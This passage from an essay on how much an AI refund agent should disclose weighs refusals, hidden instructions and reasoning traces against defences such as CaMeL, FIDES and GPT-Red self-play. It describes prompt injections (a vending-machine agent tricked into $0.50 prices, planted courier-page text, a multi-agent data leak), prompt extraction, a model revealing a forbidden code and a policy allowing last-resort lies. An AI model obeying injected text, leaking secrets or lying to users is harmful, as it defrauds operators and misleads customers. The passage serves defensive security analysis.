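Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their results support this, but the effect is tiny because defending the model is nearly always the better choice. An attacker who assumes that the target is defended will usually be right. In the refund example, by contrast, the two checks were equally good, so the customer had no way to guess which one was in use. A defender gains much from secrecy only with at least two good options, which a shop with one sensible refund policy doesn't have.

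The shop can't tell from these figures how much keeping its own rules secret would help. The experiments favored secrecy more than a conversation would, because the attacker sent a finished image and learned nothing from the target beforehand. On the other hand, the defender disclosed only one yes-or-no fact, and an agent's full rules contain far more that an attacker could use.

### When people adapt to published criteria

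Regulators face the same problem when they require organisations to disclose how software judges people. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (The Regulatory Review, June 2026), the data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes audit transparency, which gives regulators access to a system's design, training data and results, from operational transparency, which reveals the system's criteria to the people it assesses. Those people may then learn to satisfy the criteria without getting better at what the criteria are meant to measure.

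Credit scoring is one of Talbert's examples. Once people understood roughly how the scores worked, an industry emerged to raise borrowers' scores without making them more creditworthy. Hall and colleagues discuss the same effect as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They know of no good parallel in security research for a system that becomes less useful just because people know how it works.

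Talbert considers operational transparency risky when three conditions hold at once: people have strong incentives to game the system, they can work out how their inputs affect its decisions, and what it measures doesn't fully match its purpose. The refund agent meets all three because dishonest customers want money, they can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range it could fall in, and the size of a claim is a poor measure of honesty. On this view, the shop should show its rules to an auditor but not to its customers.

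One reply is that Talbert's second condition undermines the case for secrecy. If people can work out the rules from the decisions, hiding the rules achieves little, as in the game when *q* is close to 1. Someone who makes fraudulent claims for a living will learn the shop's rules by trial and error, while an honest customer who claims once a year won't, and may be refused a refund that a better photo would have secured. Learning secret rules still takes the fraudster time and risks detection, but much of the burden of secrecy falls on honest customers.

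Rules also differ in how closely what they measure matches their purpose. If the shop announces that it wants a clear photo of the damage, honest customers will send one and dishonest customers will have to fake one, so the announcement probably does more good than harm. If it announces that a third claim in a month triggers a review, a fraudster can stop at two. The shop could therefore publish the photo rule and keep the claim limit secret.

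Talbert recognises that secrecy makes it harder for people to challenge decisions, and that regulators may fail to act on what they see. Talbert therefore proposes stronger oversight, including independent auditors, compulsory reports to regulators when a system treats groups differently, and controlled access for researchers. That might work for credit scoring, where regulators already have a role. But a small shop's refund agent may never be audited, and then a wrongly refused customer is the only person outside the shop with a reason to question the decision.

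## Limiting what is explained and to whom

The shop can set how much detail the agent gives in its explanations and vary that by reader. For example, a customer could read one sentence about a refusal while an auditor reads the whole record.

### How much detail a refusal gives

The agent could answer the $340 claim in at least four ways:

- A bare refusal: the agent can't approve this refund.
- A broad category: the problem is the size of the claim.
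- The exact rule: the agent can approve up to $200, and staff decide anything larger.
- A partial answer within the rules: the agent can't approve the refund, but it records the damage, passes the claim to staff and tells the customer when to expect a decision.

In the earlier shop example, there are eight equally likely grounds for refusal, and a customer changes one part of the story at a time. If a refusal leaves *m* grounds possible, the customer needs (*m* + 1)/2 tries on average to reach the right one. The customer needs 4.5 tries after a bare refusal, 2.5 if the agent names a category covering four of the grounds, and 1 if it names the exact ground. So even a fairly vague category saves the customer 2 tries on average, more than half of the 3.5 that the exact ground would save.

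Explaining refusals in more detail saves honest customers with a fixable claim the same number of tries as dishonest ones, so changing the level of detail for every refusal can't favour honest customers. Deciding how much to explain for each reason for refusal works better. Telling customers that the order number doesn't match helps someone who mistyped it and does little for someone who never placed an order, while telling them that the photo looks edited mostly helps someone who edited it.

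If the agent withholds only some explanations, a bare refusal also gives information away. Suppose the agent names the exact ground in six of the eight cases and gives a bare refusal in the two that concern fraud. A dishonest customer who gets a bare refusal then knows that it is one of those two, and needs 1.5 tries on average instead of 4.5. The shop can make bare refusals less informative only by giving them to some honest customers as well.

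OpenAI varies how much its models should say when they refuse, depending on the request. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim (OpenAI, 2025). The model should decline and offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision, and a bare refusal counts as a mistake. A bare refusal is the right answer, however, when a user asks how to produce more of a dangerous pathogen. Where local law makes a model leave something out, OpenAI wants it to name the type of information and the reason without giving the content, which is the broad-category option from the list above.

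### Safe completions

The partial answer is the only one of the four options that a developer has compared at scale with ordinary refusals. OpenAI used to train its models to either answer or refuse a request, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method that replaced this in GPT-5.

Two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material from a distance show the old method's weakness. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. The problem is worst for dual-use requests, which seek information that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

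Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model consults OpenAI's written policy on the type of content requested before it answers. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy removed from the input, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory. It learns three kinds of response: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer without usable instructions when the topic is restricted, and a refusal with a brief reason and some alternatives when even a general answer would be unsafe.

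The second stage is reinforcement learning. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

Some invented scores show what this encourages.

| Answer to a restricted request | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
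| General answer without the dangerous detail | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The helpfulness score explicitly credits "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", so training rewards the model for explaining itself. The reward has no term for what an attacker could learn from the explanation.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways too. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, judged pairs of answers to 2,000 requests touching on illegal behaviour.

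| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, controlled comparison | 87% | 90% |
| More helpful of the pair, controlled comparison | 30% | 53% |
| Safe, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% |
| More helpful of the pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 32% | 56% |

The remaining pairs were ties. In a separate test, a model graded answers to about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3 on dual-use requests and 10 points more often on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

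Part of the reported gain in helpfulness comes from how it was scored. The grading model used a scale from 1 to 4 on which a bare refusal scores 1, so a model that stops giving bare refusals will almost automatically score higher. That probably explains much of the rise of more than one point on malicious requests in the controlled comparison. The human reviewers had no such rule and still preferred the new answers. The controlled version did slightly worse on one category, malicious requests about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor.

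None of these tests included an attacker who read an answer and tried again, so they can't show whether safe completions help or hinder such an attacker. Safe completions might hinder the attacker because, if a model decides by what its answer would contain, a better cover story should achieve less, and learning the reason for a refusal gives the attacker less to fix. (Intent still matters somewhat because, under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse anyone who clearly states a wish to do harm.) Safe completions might also help the attacker, because the two scores apply to one answer at a time and an attacker could combine several general answers that are harmless separately. Partial answers also show how far the model will go, which a bare refusal doesn't.

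A model that explains its refusals can still strongly resist attacks. GPT-5-mini belongs to the first family of models that OpenAI trained with safe completions, and PAIR never succeeded against it, even without ProAct. Whatever its refusals revealed wasn't enough for PAIR to succeed, though the training method may not be the reason it resisted.

A later paper, *ALTSTEER* (2026), describes a way to steer a model so that its refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing which requests it answers or refuses. The shop's agent would then never pay part of a forbidden refund, but would always tell the customer what to do next.

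### Rules about hidden instructions

A customer may also ask the agent directly what its instructions are. Developers have to decide how the agent should respond and whether it is allowed to lie.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 (Askell et al.) lets Claude decline to repeat its system prompt, but Claude must still be honest and shouldn't pretend that it has no instructions. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A refund agent built on Claude could therefore withhold the $200 figure, but it should tell the customer that it can't approve the claim so that they know to contact the staff.

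OpenAI's 2025 rules are more detailed and require somewhat more secrecy. A model may share some facts, such as what it is and which tools it has, but by default it should keep the text of its instructions private, including any paraphrase or outline that someone could use to reconstruct them. OpenAI compares the model to a customer-service agent who answers questions using a training manual but doesn't show it to customers or even confirm that it exists.

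In one of OpenAI's examples, which is very close to the refund agent, a company called Acme decides which of its assistant's instructions can be shared. The assistant is told that it can't give refunds, which need approval from an employee in a store, and that it should use sympathetic language when it explains this. Acme allows it to share the first instruction, which customers most need to know, but not the second. The assistant should state the refund rule when a customer asks whether it can give refunds, but simply decline when a customer demands the whole prompt.

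The model also shouldn't follow a hidden instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the operator has marked that instruction as confidential. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't use miles before giving kilometres, because silently switching units counts as misleading.

When a user asks about a confidential instruction, OpenAI says "the assistant should refuse rather than lie" by falsely answering "no". But a refusal can also reveal the answer. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent whether its limit is $150, then $200, then $250. If the agent truthfully says no to the wrong figures and declines to comment on the right one, the customer can infer the limit. A reply reveals nothing about the limit only if the agent would be equally likely to give it whatever the limit was. The agent therefore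 has to decline all such questions, including those it could harmlessly answer.

OpenAI accepts that some questions are designed so that even a refusal reveals the secret. It permits the model to lie as a last resort, when nothing else would protect information that the operator has explicitly marked as confidential, or when the user is clearly trying to trick the model. This makes refusals harder to exploit, but it also means that an honest customer who is told no hidden rule exists can't tell whether that is true.

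These rules come from the 2025 Model Spec, which OpenAI replaced on October 29, 2026. The new version is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the two versions "philosophically and practically similar" overall. However, the review concentrates on what looks new and gives the rule against lying its own section, so the exception for last-resort lies may have changed.

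Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these documents. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals", and KIberblick quotes a similar statement from OpenAI. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI published in March 2026 to measure how well models follow the Spec. This is worth measuring because, in the Nevan results, GPT-5.4 revealed a code that its instructions told it never to reveal.

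### Full traces, summaries or nothing

Developers have the same choice about how much of a reasoning trace to show. According to a copy of OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, users don't see the model's hidden chain of thought, except perhaps as a summary. OpenAI's stated reasons are that the trace may contain material that breaks its policies, such as the model considering an answer that it then rejects, and that competitors could benefit from reading it. OpenAI doesn't list the risk that attackers could study the trace to plan their next attempt.

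The same rule applies to developers who build on OpenAI's models. If the shop's agent runs on one of these models, the shop may also get only a summary, and only OpenAI can read the full trace. An operator that wants to check its agent's reasoning has to consider this when choosing a model.

Anthropic has also limited access to raw reasoning since it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible. When it released Claude 4 in May 2025, it began to summarise long traces and told developers who needed the raw text to contact its sales team. K2 Think's website, by contrast, showed the model's reasoning to every user.

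A summary protects the shop only if it leaves out information a dishonest customer could use. In the earlier example of a claim with five details, a customer who learned which ones had failed needed two attempts at most. The one-line summary "the photo and the delivery date did not match our records" gives that customer everything that mattered in the trace, while a long summary of how the agent looked up the order and read the returns policy reveals almost nothing useful. A shop that relies on summaries should therefore set rules about their content rather than their length.

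No experiment seems to have compared attackers who see the full trace, a summary, or neither. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, seeing the full trace raised the attacker's success rate by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the target. A faithful summary would presumably help the attacker no more than that, and might not help at all.

### Fuller access for some readers

The shop can also vary the explanation by reader. Its fraud team might see every trace, an outside auditor might see a sample of refused claims with the rules that applied, and the customer might get a short reason. This preserves more of the explanations' value than cutting detail for everyone, because most of the people who look for faults in the agent aren't the ones who attack it.

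Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has given different audiences different levels of detail about general-purpose models. Regulators can request technical documentation, companies that build on a model get the information they need to use it, and the public gets a summary of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute tests models such as GPT-6 Astra in far more depth than a customer could. These arrangements mostly concern models, so a shop that wants someone to review its refund agent's decisions has to arrange that itself.

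The shop could also delay its explanations, for example by publishing each fraud check a month after retiring it. By then the check may be useless to an attacker, but a customer with an old complaint can still use it.

The shop could also prove that it hadn't changed the rule since it took effect. It would put the rule and a long random number through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to reverse, and publish the code on the day the rule takes effect. When it later released the rule and the number, anyone could run the same calculation and compare the codes. Without the random number, a customer who knew the rule's wording and only needed the limit could try all 1,000 whole-dollar amounts in a fraction of a second and see which one produced the published code.

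Claude's constitution leaked before Anthropic published it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025. Claude had learned the document in training, since it was not in the system prompt, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that it was real. Anthropic released the full text on January 21, 2026, free for anyone to reuse. It is more than ten times as long as the system prompt Anthropic had already published for the same model. Evidently, rules can become public even when they are trained into a model instead of written in its prompt.

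The least visible option is to keep a log of the agent's reasoning and actions, hidden from the customer, that staff read if something goes wrong. This works for a refund that the shop can reverse or afford to lose. It does little to protect a payment that nobody can recover, unless a person or program checks the log before the money is sent.

### The options applied to the refund agent

In the table, M marks entries based on experiments and R marks entries based on reasoning. None of the experiments used a refund agent like the shop's, so even the M entries are only a guide.

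| Option | What the customer learns | What an attacker learns | What an overseer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | That the claim failed (R) | One yes or no, and the $200 limit after ten of them (R) | The full log (R) |
| Broad category | Which part of the claim to look at (R) | Which part to change, but not by how much (R) | The full log (R) |
| Exact rule | The limit and who decides larger claims (R) | The limit, from one answer (R) | The full log, plus complaints from customers who notice the agent misapplying the rule (R) |
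| Partial answer | What happens next; reviewers found such answers more helpful (M) | That staff check large claims (R) | The full log and the staff's own decision (R) |
| Private system prompt, with no denial that it exists | What the agent can't do (R) | Less of the prompt: one extraction method recovered 15% of its keywords instead of 50% (M) | The full prompt (R) |
| Summary of the reasoning | The main reason, if the summary includes it (R) | Something between nothing and the value of the full trace (R) | The full trace, if the model's developer shares it (R) |
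| Full trace for overseers only | Only what the reply contains (R) | Nothing from the trace unless it leaks; seeing it was worth 2–12 points (M) | Better detection than from actions alone in ordinary tests (M) |
| Rules published after the shop replaces them | Which rule decided an old claim (R) | Rules that no longer apply (R) | A dated record to compare with the log (R) |

The last column hardly changes over the first four rows, because the shop can keep the same log whatever the agent tells the customer. The harm from less detailed refusals therefore falls almost entirely on customers rather than overseers. The third row is an exception, because customers who know the exact rule can report mistakes that the staff would otherwise miss.

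For this rule, the exact-rule and partial-answer options look best, because the limit is easy to find anyway and an honest customer needs to know that a person will look at the claim. A bare refusal, with the reason kept in the log, would better suit a check for edited photos.

### Impostors, omissions and the choice of inspector

Explaining more to trusted people gives others a reason to impersonate them. If the agent explained its fraud checks to anyone who claimed to be an auditor, and ten dishonest customers made the same claim for every real auditor, only one claim in eleven would be genuine. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec accounts for this risk in an example where a man asks for political arguments tailored to himself. The model should give only general ones, because otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the target.

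Asking people who they are also does little to help honest users. When students in the cyber defence contest told models that they had permission, the models refused them more often. The shop should therefore tie fuller access to something outside the conversation, such as a staff login. Attackers can steal logins, but they have to target a few accounts that the shop can watch, instead of typing a claim that any customer could make.

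Summaries may also omit what an overseer needs. A model usually writes them, and its mistakes add to any in the trace. If the trace omits the influence of a planted web page on the decision, an accurate summary will omit it too. Sometimes there is no summary at all, as in the tests of Astra. If the shop tells the summariser to remove whatever would help a fraudster, it will often remove what a wrongly refused customer would need for an appeal, since both want to know how close the decision was and what would have changed it.

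The hardest objection to answer is that selective disclosure lets a company choose its own critics. It can choose a friendly auditor, turn away a persistent researcher and describe both decisions as security. Anthropic's publication of Claude's system prompts before 2026 was useful, but readers had no way of knowing that a much longer document also shaped the model's behaviour. They learned of it because one user got the model to recite it.

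A company can reduce this problem by disclosing that it is withholding something. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, takes this approach to the safety documents that large developers must publish. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The shop could easily do something similar by stating in its returns policy that it runs two fraud checks it doesn't describe and keeps a copy of the rules behind every refusal. A customer in a dispute would then know what to ask for, and a court or regulator could order the shop to produce it.

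## Defences that hold when the rules are known

If the payment system, rather than the model, enforces the $200 limit, a customer who knows the limit still can't get more, and the agent can tell anyone who asks what it is.

### Moving the limit out of the model

In this version of the shop, the agent can request a refund but can't pay it. The request goes to a payment service, which is ordinary software. The service adds the requested amount to whatever the shop has already refunded on the order, and pays if the total is $200 or less. Otherwise it waits for a staff member to log in and approve the refund. Checking the total stops a customer from avoiding approval by splitting a $340 claim into two claims of $170.

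The shop also keeps passwords and permissions out of the prompt, as OWASP recommends. The payment service holds the password for the shop's bank account, so the model never reads it and can't repeat it. Permissions depend on who has logged in, so a customer can't get a manager's permissions by telling the agent that they manage the shop.

An agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office seems to have lacked a check of this kind. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model, a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attack used made-up details to suggest that the message came from a trusted administrator. Software that required an administrator's login for these actions would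 have blocked them, whatever the message claimed.

Even with the payment check, a dishonest customer can talk the agent into refunding $150 for a table that isn't broken. But the shop can calculate its worst case in advance. With 500 orders a month, even if every customer fooled the agent, it couldn't refund more than $100,000 a month without staff approval, and a monthly cap could lower that figure.

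### Blocking actions by source

A prompt injection can misuse a customer's legitimate permissions. If customers can change the account that receives their refunds, so can an agent acting for them, and an attacker could make it do so by planting text on a courier's page. The customer's login is genuine, so a permission check would let the change through. To stop it, the software has to track where the instruction came from.

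In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing such an agent between two models. One plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the CaMeL system applies this idea. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data, and the agent then follows that program. A web page can affect which of the program's branches runs but can't add a step.

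*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the model plan one step at a time and labels every piece of information. The label records whether the information is trusted and who may read it. Anything the model writes is labelled according to what the model has read. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it.

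Suppose a customer writes that a $120 lamp never arrived, and asks for a refund if the courier has lost it. FIDES could handle the request like this:

1. The customer's message and the system prompt count as trusted. The model calls a tool that opens the courier's page.
2. FIDES labels the page's text as untrusted, stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model has a second, isolated model read the text and say whether the parcel is lost. The only possible answers are yes and no.
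4. The answer is yes, so the planning model requests a $120 refund to the card that paid for the order.
5. Before the payment tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels on the request. The shop's policy allows a decision that depends on a single yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source, so the refund goes ahead.

Now suppose the page contains text instructing the agent to send the money to a different account. The text might mislead the isolated model, but that model can only answer yes or no. If the planning model opens the variable and reads the page itself, the code treats everything it writes afterwards as untrusted and blocks the payment. The block doesn't depend on whether the text looks like an attack, so better wording won't get past it. An attacker could still fake the delivery status, which might trigger a refund to the customer's own card.

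### What the checks stop and what they cost

FIDES is meant to work against attackers who know the rules. Costa and colleagues treat the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools as public. They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with an attack that assumes the attacker knows which tools the agent has. An ordinary agent running on GPT-4o fell for 152 injections, and FIDES with its checks on fell for none. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues looked at them by hand and judged that none was a real injection.)

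The checks also stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

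Averaged over the four groups, the unprotected agent completed 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES can't allow that if an attacker might have written the file. Other failures happened because GPT-4o used variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

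CaMeL's policy checks also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but each model completed only 37.5% of the tasks. With the checks off, the models completed 67% and 71%, and a few attacks succeeded.

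CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without extra policies on industrial tasks that several agents share. It lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Comparing completion rates with those of an unprotected agent may also make the checks look worse than they are. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that many products without such checks ask a person to approve every consequential action. Where every such action needs approval, an ordinary agent on o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without help. FIDES completed 50.1%, because it needs approval only for actions that break its policy.

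Kolluri and colleagues then told the agent its own policies and taught it to plan around them. The share of tasks it completed without help rose to 59.1%. On o4-mini, the number of approvals that successful tasks needed fell from 36.8 to 19.2. Part of the gain came from another change, which let the agent ask a person to vouch for a whole document instead of approving each action that depended on it. A developer who relies on secret rules might hesitate to put them in the model's instructions, but with FIDES there is no reason to hesitate, because its checks don't depend on secrecy.

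Computing costs vary widely too. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer. Costa and colleagues say they haven't optimized FIDES for efficiency.

### An attacker who controls the model

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence for browser agents against a much stronger attacker, who could choose a model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. Reading the model's reasoning would not help such an attacker, who already controls what the model does next.

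SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks with each of five models and completed 67–86% of ordinary tasks. Under the same assumption, 53–73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, an earlier defence that asks for approval when an agent moves information between websites.

These results depend on accurate labels. A shopping page can contain the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's saved card number, and only the site's operator knows which is which. SPIDES requires operators to label these parts in the page's code, and users to list the sites whose operators they trust. Zverev and colleagues built 28 labelled websites for their tests. If a trusted site left its reviews unlabelled, they would be labelled trusted and public by default, so an attacker could plant instructions in a review.

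Information can also lose its label when it passes between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The first agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The second summarised them and passed the summary to the third as part of an ordinary request. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

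In a larger test, applying CaMeL to each agent separately cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and every attack that still succeeded involved a handover of this kind. When Peters-Gill and colleagues then made the agents send labelled instructions and data separately, no attacks succeeded. The shop would need the same arrangement if its refund agent passed work to a separate email agent.

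### Openness with the customer but not with web pages

Labels that record who may read something let an agent explain itself to its user without revealing anything to the websites it visits. If the shop marks the system prompt and the conversation as readable only by the shop and the customer, whatever the model writes after reading them, including its reasoning, gets the same label. The agent can then show its reasoning to the customer, but the code stops it from typing that reasoning into a form on the courier's site, because the courier isn't a permitted reader. The tracking tool can take the parcel number directly from the order record, so the model never has to write anything to the courier.

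The shop would have to set this up itself. FIDES treats the system prompt and the user's message as public unless the operator labels them otherwise. The policy that Kolluri and colleagues use also lets an agent send out private data if the agent decided to before reading anything untrusted. To keep the reasoning away from websites in every case, the shop would need a policy that always checks who will receive the data.

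Even then, a website's owner can learn a little from what the agent does, such as which links it opens. FIDES doesn't hide these actions, because doing so would rule out too many useful tasks. It also doesn't check replies to the user by default, so text on a courier's page could put a false delivery date in the agent's answer.

The owner of the page could also open a customer account and read the agent's explanations there. Separating the two audiences protects information about one customer's case, but not rules that the agent explains to everyone. The shop still needs checks that work when attackers know those rules.

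### Training against an attacker that adapts

Developers can also train the model itself to resist informed attackers. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, which learned by self-play, in which an attacking model and its targets train against each other.

In each round, the training system picks a task, a target and a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, such as leaking a password. It lets GPT-Red alter one thing that the target will read, such as a search result. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. GPT-Red earns a reward if its final version works and stays within the rules, while the target earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training then adjusts both models, so once a target learns to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another.

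In early experiments with a single target, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many targets at once, which pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses. GPT-Red often had access to the target's probabilities for each word, so the targets faced a better-informed attacker than most products will.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on scenarios from a public contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, even though it could practise on the model first. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for that contest. Resistance to user messages containing fake reasoning rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6, although the two models also differ in other ways.

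GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, where it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. GPT-Red both supplied the training attacks and carried out the contest-based test, so the figure of under 4% may not apply to attackers who work differently. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

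GPT-Red has also had less training on long conversations and jailbreaks, the methods a dishonest customer would be most likely to use. Self-play makes mistakes rarer but doesn't limit how much money each one can cost, so the shop also needs the payment check.

### Limits on attempts

An explanation that helps an attacker makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, so the shop can offset some of that help by allowing fewer attempts. In the earlier example, an attacker with ten attempts and no reasons succeeded about 18% of the time. With reasons, an attacker with six attempts would succeed 17% of the time, so the shop could start giving reasons and cut the limit from ten attempts to six without making a successful attack more likely.

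That calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to work, but attackers who learn from replies improve as they go. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The first succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of attempts. A limit on attempts therefore removes the later ones, which would have benefited most from earlier explanations. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers also kept finding new successes long after their first 150 queries.

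A cap on attempts can also protect a secret that leaks gradually. GPT-Red worked out a hidden four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possibilities, much as the customer did with the refund limit. After five yes-or-no answers, a customer searching 1,000 possible refund limits still has about 31 left. But the cap can't keep the refund limit secret if the agent states it in its first refusal.

Even CaMeL needs a cap on reruns. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL retries failed programs, and that private data can determine whether a check blocks a program. Each run can then reveal one yes-or-no fact about that data, and an attacker who can trigger unlimited reruns can recover the whole secret.

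An attacker can easily avoid a limit on each conversation by starting another one, so the shop should count attempts across an account's history. It could look for repeated refusals, several versions of the same story, or claims that get closer and closer to a particular amount. Linking accounts that share a payment card or delivery address would make it harder to start again with a new account. Refund claims are easier to limit because each one needs a real order.

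There seems to be little published evidence on how well this works for AI agents. The closest results come from Jain and colleagues' experiments with shorter histories, where attacks succeeded much less often once the defending model could see earlier rounds. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that most defences act before the model produces its output, while relatively few monitor what happens afterwards.

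False alarms are likely to be a problem. Suppose 10,000 customers make claims in a year and 100 of them are dishonest. A rule that flags 80% of the dishonest customers and 2% of the honest ones will flag 80 dishonest customers and 198 honest ones. About seven in ten flagged customers are honest, so the shop should have staff review these accounts instead of blocking them automatically.

Limits also do little against an attacker who practises elsewhere, as GPT-Red did before it approached the real vending machine.

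### Judgments that software can't make

The payment service can enforce the $200 limit by comparing two numbers. A rule like "do not help with weapons" can't be enforced this way. The same chemistry can be harmless in a school lesson and dangerous in instructions for a bomb, so a person or a program has to read the text to tell which it is. The developer can restrict the model's tools or require proof of identity for sensitive subjects, but whether a particular answer is acceptable still depends on what the answer means.

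Tracking sources doesn't solve this problem. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks because they assume the user can be trusted. FIDES and CaMeL rest on the same assumption, so they wouldn't stop a customer who lies about a broken table.

The meaning of information can matter in payments as well. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, which tracks where information comes from but can decide in advance to trust some of it. It resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment. Stopping the agent from trusting the file blocked this attack, but also prevented it from completing tasks that legitimately depended on a file.

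Judgments about meaning therefore still rely on learned behaviour, either in the agent's own model or in a second model that screens its output. In tests on two small open models, Mia and colleagues found that a model that refuses plainly harmful requests may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. They also found that an agent can give a safe final answer after unsafe planning or tool use. Filtering outputs, as Quarkslab advises, can stop a harmful answer from reaching the user, but it can't undo a payment the agent has already made.

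Knowing how a model makes these judgments can still help an attacker. If the agent explains what made one photo of damage look suspicious, the attacker may submit a better fake next time, and no check in the payment service will catch a convincing fake photo of damage to a $150 table.
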